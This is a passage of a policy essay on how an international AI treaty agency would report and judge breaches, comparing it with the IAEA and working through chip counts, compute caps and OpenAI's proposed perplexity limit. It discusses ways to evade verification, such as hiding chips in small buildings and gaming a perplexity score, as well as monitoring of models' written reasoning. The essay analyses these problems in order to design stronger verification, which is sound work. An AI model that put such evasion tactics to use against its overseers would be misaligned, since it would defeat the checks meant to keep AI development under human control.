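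*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* outlines a more conventional division of roles. States would first agree on a general convention and then add a protocol that sorts AI systems by risk, from those that need no international rules to those that nobody may develop yet. The protocol could create a council to make political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor their implementation, and "an adjudication mechanism to settle disputes".

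This design comes closer than the others to separating the investigator from the judge. An AI tribunal would matter more than the IAEA's arbitrators if it could review a finding of breach. But the drafters could equally treat such a finding as one of the council's "key political decisions", and the tribunal might then hear only disagreements over interpretation.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes that countries build AGI (AI that matches people's abilities in every area) together, in an organisation modelled on Intelsat, which states founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The project would have a monopoly on building AGI, either in law or in practice. If the monopoly were set in law, the typical violation would be a rival project, and whoever judged compliance would have to decide whether a company's new model was an attempt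 at AGI or an ordinary product.

The campaign group ControlAI begins its plan, *A Narrow Path*, with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. *Local detours on a narrow path*, which examines that first phase, describes a treaty meant to block the technical routes to misaligned superintelligence and set up institutions for stable enforcement worldwide. National regulators would do part of the work, but critics doubt that China's political system could accommodate independent regulators. If a regulator answers to the government whose conduct is in question, an international agency cannot simply accept its reports as evidence.

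In June 2026, ControlAI's founder repeated the call for a ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), arguing that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That may be a good reason to sign a treaty, but someone would still have to judge whether countries comply. Scher and colleagues also think a race to superintelligence would have no winner, yet they expect governments to fear that their rivals will cheat.

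### What governments and the UN have proposed

The most important official proposal of late 2026 is a joint statement from September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders and ministers from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa.

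The statement does not specify who would report a violation or who would judge that one had occurred. The leaders also used the cautious phrase "enable verification", although Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that the new body would "verify compliance". An institution could enable verification by lending equipment and experts to governments that check one another, as in MIRI's draft. To verify compliance, it would have to judge for itself whether governments were complying.

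"Convene states" is similarly modest. It would give someone the job of announcing that a model had crossed a threshold, which could matter a great deal. But the announcement would be about the model's abilities, and governments would then meet without any finding against the country where a company had built it.

Neither the United States nor China signed the call. Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, noted that it resembled a proposal by the AI company Anthropic for a global body. Britain did not sign either, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. The divide between the United States and China makes MIRI's two-member Council look especially far off, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the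 divide grew over the summer.

By July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, but disagreed about the American government's role in it. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), President Trump and a group of executives settled in September on an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, which makes a company the first judge of its own conduct.

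The UN already has two bodies for AI, and neither can find that a state has broken a rule. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess research on the risks and benefits of AI but do not prescribe policy. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting for governments, companies and other groups. In its statement to the first session in Geneva in July, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the European Union called the Dialogue the first dedicated meeting on the subject for all UN members. The panel can report that AI in general has become more dangerous, but it has no inspectors and no agreement to judge a state against.

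Guterres wants more than this. On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, he asked governments to agree on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (Euronews, 2026) gives the deadline as one year. "Oversight" could mean anything from an annual survey to a binding verdict. Guterres is about to leave office, so his successor would have to pursue the idea. This is one reason why *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of the next Secretary-General critical.

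The table compares the texts that assign at least some of these roles, with the IAEA in the first row and the leaders' call and the UN's current bodies in the last two.

| Proposal or body | Who reports | Who judges | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspectors, through the Director General | The Board, by simple majority | "Non-compliance", which has no agreed definition |
| Scher and colleagues, ordinary procedure | Member states accuse; inspectors and the technical body supply information | The Executive Council, probably by consensus | Numerical limits on training and chips; no stated standard of proof |
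| Scher and colleagues, Protective Actions | The state that acts | The same state, with a later review by the Executive Council | "Credible evidence" |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | AI safety institutes | The same institutes, on when to pause | "Unacceptable" risk |
| *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* | An agency that monitors implementation | An adjudication mechanism for disputes; a council for political decisions | Common safety standards for each level of risk |
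| Leaders' call of September 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Capability thresholds, but only for convening states |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | The panel, on AI in general | Nobody | None |

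## Would the head of an AI agency have the same discretion?

The IAEA Director General has had freedom in his wording because no binding text defines non-compliance, the evidence usually allows an innocent explanation, and the Board of Governors learns most of the facts from his staff and is often divided. An AI agency could differ on all four of these conditions. Its head would probably have less freedom than the Director General when reporting how many chips a state has, and more when reporting what the state did with them.

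### A breach with a number in it

An AI treaty could define its central breach precisely, which nobody has managed for nuclear safeguards. If the treaty banned training a model with more than 10^26 operations, for example, a state that did so would be in breach whatever it intended. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which set a strict cap of this kind. The caps range from 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft to 10^27 in two others, including ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*.

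Deciding what to count is harder. Suppose the cap is 10^26 operations, and a company uses 9 × 10^25 to train a model. It then uses the same number again for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The company has broken the cap only if both stages count as one training run. MIRI's draft avoids the problem by giving further training its own, lower cap. *A Narrow Path* has no such figure and requires a licence for changes that increase a model's capabilities, so somebody has to judge whether a particular change did.

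A fixed threshold also goes out of date. As algorithms improve, a developer needs fewer operations to build an equally dangerous model, so Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold. If they could not agree to lower it, the head of the agency would be monitoring training runs that were legal but possibly dangerous, and could describe them only with words like "concern", which a Director General already has the most freedom to use.

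### Chips are easy to count, but their use is hard to read

Chips are separate items, unlike uranium powder, so a registry can list them one by one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that high-end AI chips have few other uses and normally sit in large buildings that use a lot of power, whereas data and algorithms take up almost no space. Only a handful of companies make the essential parts, so Koopmanschap and Barten think a treaty could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored site.

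Even counting requires decisions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) lists the difficulty of defining an "AI chip" among the problems of any monitoring system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspections as usable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an assessment that the most demanding audits, meant to catch active deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

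The bigger problem is that a perfect count doesn't show what the chips were used for. If a state makes a bomb from declared uranium, it has less uranium left to show the inspectors. But a state that trains a forbidden model still has every chip, so there is no gap in its accounts, however many times its engineers copy the model.

Inspectors would therefore have to work out how the chips were used from other evidence, such as electricity consumption. Suppose 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, train a model for 25 days. No training run uses the full capacity of its chips. If this one uses 40 percent, it performs about 8.6 × 10^25 operations, which is under a cap of 10^26. If it uses 50 percent, which Baker and colleagues describe as commonly achieved, it performs about 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the cap. They list estimating this percentage from physical measurements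 as an unsolved problem. Until it is solved, the head of the agency could honestly report either total as his best estimate.

Scher and colleagues would avoid part of this problem by letting the technical body slow the connections between chips, so that the chips could run finished models but not train large new ones. An inspector can check a slow connection much more easily than he can reconstruct a month of computing. But such measures must also withstand attempts to defeat them, and Scher and Thiergart warn that verification that resists highly capable AI may be very difficult to build.

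### Who else knows the facts?

The IAEA's Board of Governors has few ways to check what inspectors report from inside a plant, but outsiders can learn more about AI hardware. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Baker and colleagues treat national intelligence as a separate layer of verification, which a state may be able to use without anyone's permission. If the head of an AI agency played down a hidden data centre, the United States or China might publish its location.

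Intelligence services would know less about what happens inside a company. The closest existing example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic but gave the company the right to remove confidential information from the published text. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

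A reader of that assessment has to rely on METR's choice of words, much as a governor without technical staff relies on the Director General's. METR reduced the problem by publishing a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The head of an AI agency could attach a similar table to every report with little effort, and the Director General could start now.

Having more than one set of inspectors would also help, because if they disagreed, no single official would control the account of what they found. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it planned to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. However, a company can withdraw an invitation more easily than a state can withdraw from a treaty.

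Baker and colleagues describe a more technical way to protect secrets. Software would examine a company's code and data on a secure computer and tell the inspectors only whether the company complied. The head would have little to interpret in a yes or no answer, but whoever wrote the software would have made the important decisions beforehand. If the answer looked wrong, the head would have to ask the state to reveal more, and the state could refuse.

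### A council of rivals

Undecided governments on the IAEA Board can abstain or change sides, so the wording of a report might change the result of a vote. The council in MIRI's draft would have only two members, the United States and China, and no wording would persuade either to vote for its own punishment.

The head's words could still have serious effects under MIRI's draft, because it lets a state use force on "credible evidence" without waiting for a finding. If the head wrote that a training run had "very likely" taken place, the other superpower could quote that as its evidence. A state could already cite the IAEA's reports on Iran to justify an attack, but MIRI's draft would give such an attack a legal basis.

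In a larger council, many members would have neither advanced chips nor intelligence services able to find other countries' chips. They would depend on the head's account about as much as the IAEA's smaller members depend on the Director General's, and he would have undecided governments to persuade.

### An inspection that comes up 8,000 chips short

Imagine a treaty that caps training at 10^26 operations. A state declares 100,000 chips, and inspectors find 92,000. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, of which training uses 40 percent. The missing chips could then perform

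8,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.2 × 10^18 operations per second,

and would reach the cap in 10^26 ÷ (3.2 × 10^18) ≈ 31 million seconds, or about 362 days.

For an agency that counted chips once a year, 8,000 chips would thus be roughly equivalent to a significant quantity. If it counted every 90 days and resolved each gap before the next count, a state would have to hide about 32,000 chips to reach the cap between counts. The result also depends heavily on the cap. 8,000 chips would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 in less than four days but take about ten years to reach 10^27.

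The arithmetic restricts what the head can honestly write. Even at perfect efficiency, the missing chips would need 145 days to reach the cap. If inspectors saw all 100,000 chips 60 days ago, the missing ones cannot have broken the cap by themselves, and it would be misleading to suggest that they might have. At 50 percent efficiency they could get there in 289 days. Between day 145 and day 289, the answer depends on how good the state's engineers are, and here the head has real discretion. (The treaty would also have to specify which operations count, because many AI chips run about twice as fast when they use less precise numbers.)

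He could choose among at least five phrases:

| Phrase | What he would need to know | What it would set off |
|---|---|---|
| "Inspectors counted 92,000 of the 100,000 declared chips" | The result of the count | A request for an explanation |
| "Breach of the duty to declare" | That the inspectors counted correctly and the state had not reported moving or losing chips | A demand to correct the declaration, and any penalty for a false one |
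| "Serious concern" | Nothing that a text defines | Nothing automatic, but governments could quote it |
| "Not able to verify that the state has kept to the cap" | That enough time has passed for a forbidden run, and that a search has failed to find the chips | Action by the council, if the treaty has an equivalent of paragraph 19 |
| "Breach of the training cap" | That a run took place, for example from a whistleblower, computer logs or the model itself | A finding and penalties |

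The declaration is the easiest case, because the state should have reported it if the chips were broken, in a repair shop or sold. The head's main temptation would be to write "breach" without naming the obligation, because many readers would take the word to mean a forbidden training run, so he should always name the obligation.

The head of an AI agency could not rely on satellites to find the chips. About 8,000 of them draw 8 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellite pictures reliably reveal data centres only above about 10 megawatts (some 10,000 H100 chips). Their figure comes from a single test of a computer program, which found every site above that size and missed all four below it. The largest of those four drew only 3.2 megawatts, so the test is weak evidence about an 8-megawatt site. But a state could also split the chips among eight buildings, whose cooling equipment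 would look like that of a hospital or a supermarket.

Baker and colleagues write that an agency with such ambiguous findings could ask for clarification, then concentrate its inspections on the suspicious sites and people, and then request more intrusive access. In an extreme case, it could demand that the state switch off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation. Here a pause would stop only the 92,000 chips that inspectors can already see, not any hidden ones, so it would only put pressure on the state, at great expense.

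Suppose the 8,000 chips turn up in a warehouse after 14 months. If they were uranium, the agency's head could count them and close the case. But he cannot tell from the chips whether they spent those months in boxes or training a model, and any such model could now be anywhere. He would have to choose, possibly for years, between reporting the matter as resolved and reporting it as "not able to verify". Software therefore gives him more discretion than uranium would, even though the chips themselves are easier to account for.

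### What perplexity leaves to judgment

OpenAI has suggested limiting how capable a model is, regardless of how much computing went into it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), by the company's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a shared measure. A model reads a text it has not seen and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and average this over the text. The result is the log-perplexity, or loss, and a lower figure means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a 50 percent chance would score 0.69.

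Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.7. He asks developers not to cross agreed limits until they reach a "concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring AI (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

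Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but pointed out that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. As Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic's post warns that a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the intervening time to find better ways to train models.

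A limit on loss would miss large gains in capability. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If governments had set a limit on loss just beyond GPT-4's in 2023, the head of an agency could have reported full compliance throughout one of the fastest periods of progress in AI.

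Even the score depends on choices that look technical. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 70. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, they score 0.70 and 0.56. With a minimum of 0.68, only the second would be in breach. An agency could fix this by measuring loss per character on a common text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could produce a shared dataset fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

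Deliberate cheating is harder to deal with. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Because it gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, its perplexity is infinite, and it would comply with any limit. Auditors would catch this at once, but a company might also have a plausible commercial reason to change its training objective or add data that happens to worsen the score. Larsen and colleagues think it could be "genuinely quite unclear" what counts as gaming.

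An agency head who reported "gaming" would be accusing a company of bad faith as well as giving its score, so he would have at least as much discretion as a Director General who writes "concealment". He would also need discretion to decide whether developers had reached the milestone that lifts the limit. Pachocki's example is a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning, and an inspector can't identify one by counting. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal if a reasonable third party adjudicates, and that third party would need most of the powers discussed here.

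### Four ways to write the treaty

The drafters could copy the IAEA and let the agency's head choose the wording. This would suit the agency's first years, when nobody could foresee what violations would look like and any list of terms would soon seem incomplete. The drawback is inconsistency, as in ElBaradei's reports on South Korea and Egypt. Inconsistency would be a bigger problem in a dispute between the United States and China, because the losing side would search the wording for bias.

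An AI agency could require its head to use a fixed scale of terms with set consequences. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a scale that could serve as a model. It uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66 percent, "very likely" for at least 90 percent and "virtually certain" for at least 99 percent. Amano gave no probability when he said the Syrian site was "very likely" a reactor, so each governor had to guess what he meant. Readers need to see the numbers next to the words. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people read the panel's terms as probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended.

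The climate panel attaches no penalties to its terms, but an AI treaty could. If the treaty ordered a pause whenever the head wrote that a breach was "very likely", a head who thought a pause would start a crisis could write "likely" instead. ElBaradei avoided "non-compliance" partly because people believed the word would send Iran to the Security Council, and a treaty that made such a link certain would strengthen the motive to avoid such words. It would be safer to define the terms and attach automatic consequences only to facts inspectors can count, such as missing chips.

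**A treaty could set a deadline.** If a state had not resolved a gap within, say, 30 days, the inability to verify would count as a breach. This would stop a state from gaining time with endless talks. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation. Drafters could calculate the deadline. Thirty days is well short of the at least 145 days that 8,000 chips would need, but it would be far too slow under MIRI's much lower cap.

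The World Trade Organization (WTO) shows how to protect such a rule from a veto. Its members adopt a dispute panel's ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. An AI council could use this "reverse consensus" so that a finding of breach would stand after 30 days unless every member voted to set it aside. But governments that cannot block a ruling may block the appointment of judges. The United States refused to approve new members of the WTO's appeals body, which could no longer hear cases after December 2019. A losing government could then stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing it. In an AI agency, governments would probably fight over the appointment of the head instead.

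A deadline can also put a state in breach for something it did not cause. Under a 30-day rule, Iran would have been in breach by mid-July 2025 because inspections had stopped when Israel bombed the country. An exception for outside causes would be fair, but somebody would have to decide who caused the interruption, and the head would regain much of the discretion that the deadline took away. The drafters should at least count the days from the inspection, because if they counted from the head's report, the head could delay a breach by delaying the report.

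**A separate panel of fact-finders.** The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons did something like this for Syria. One team established whether chemical weapons had been used, and from 2019 another worked to identify who was responsible. The second team names a perpetrator when it has "reasonable grounds" to believe the evidence points to one, a lower standard than a criminal court's. An accused state can learn from such a standard what the investigators must show, but no IAEA text sets one for the Director General's reports.

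A panel would suit disputes such as whether a company gamed its perplexity score, because its members could be specialists who did not also negotiate with the state. The main drawback is delay. The chemical weapons team published its conclusion on the Douma attack in January 2023, almost five years after the attack. In the example, the missing chips could have reached the cap four times in that period. Russia also disputed the chemical weapons team's right to exist. Choosing the panel's members would be a political decision, and the members would need access to the company secrets that states most want to protect.

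For the 8,000 chips, the best arrangement would probably combine parts of these designs. The inspectors would send their count to every member of the council on the same day, so the head could not omit or withhold it. The 30-day deadline would apply only to the duty to account for the chips, and missing it would lead to more inspections but not to sanctions. The head would use defined terms to report how likely he thought a forbidden training run was, and a panel would examine his reasoning if the state objected. One drawback is that every council member would learn roughly how much computing power each state had and where, which would be useful to rival armed forces.
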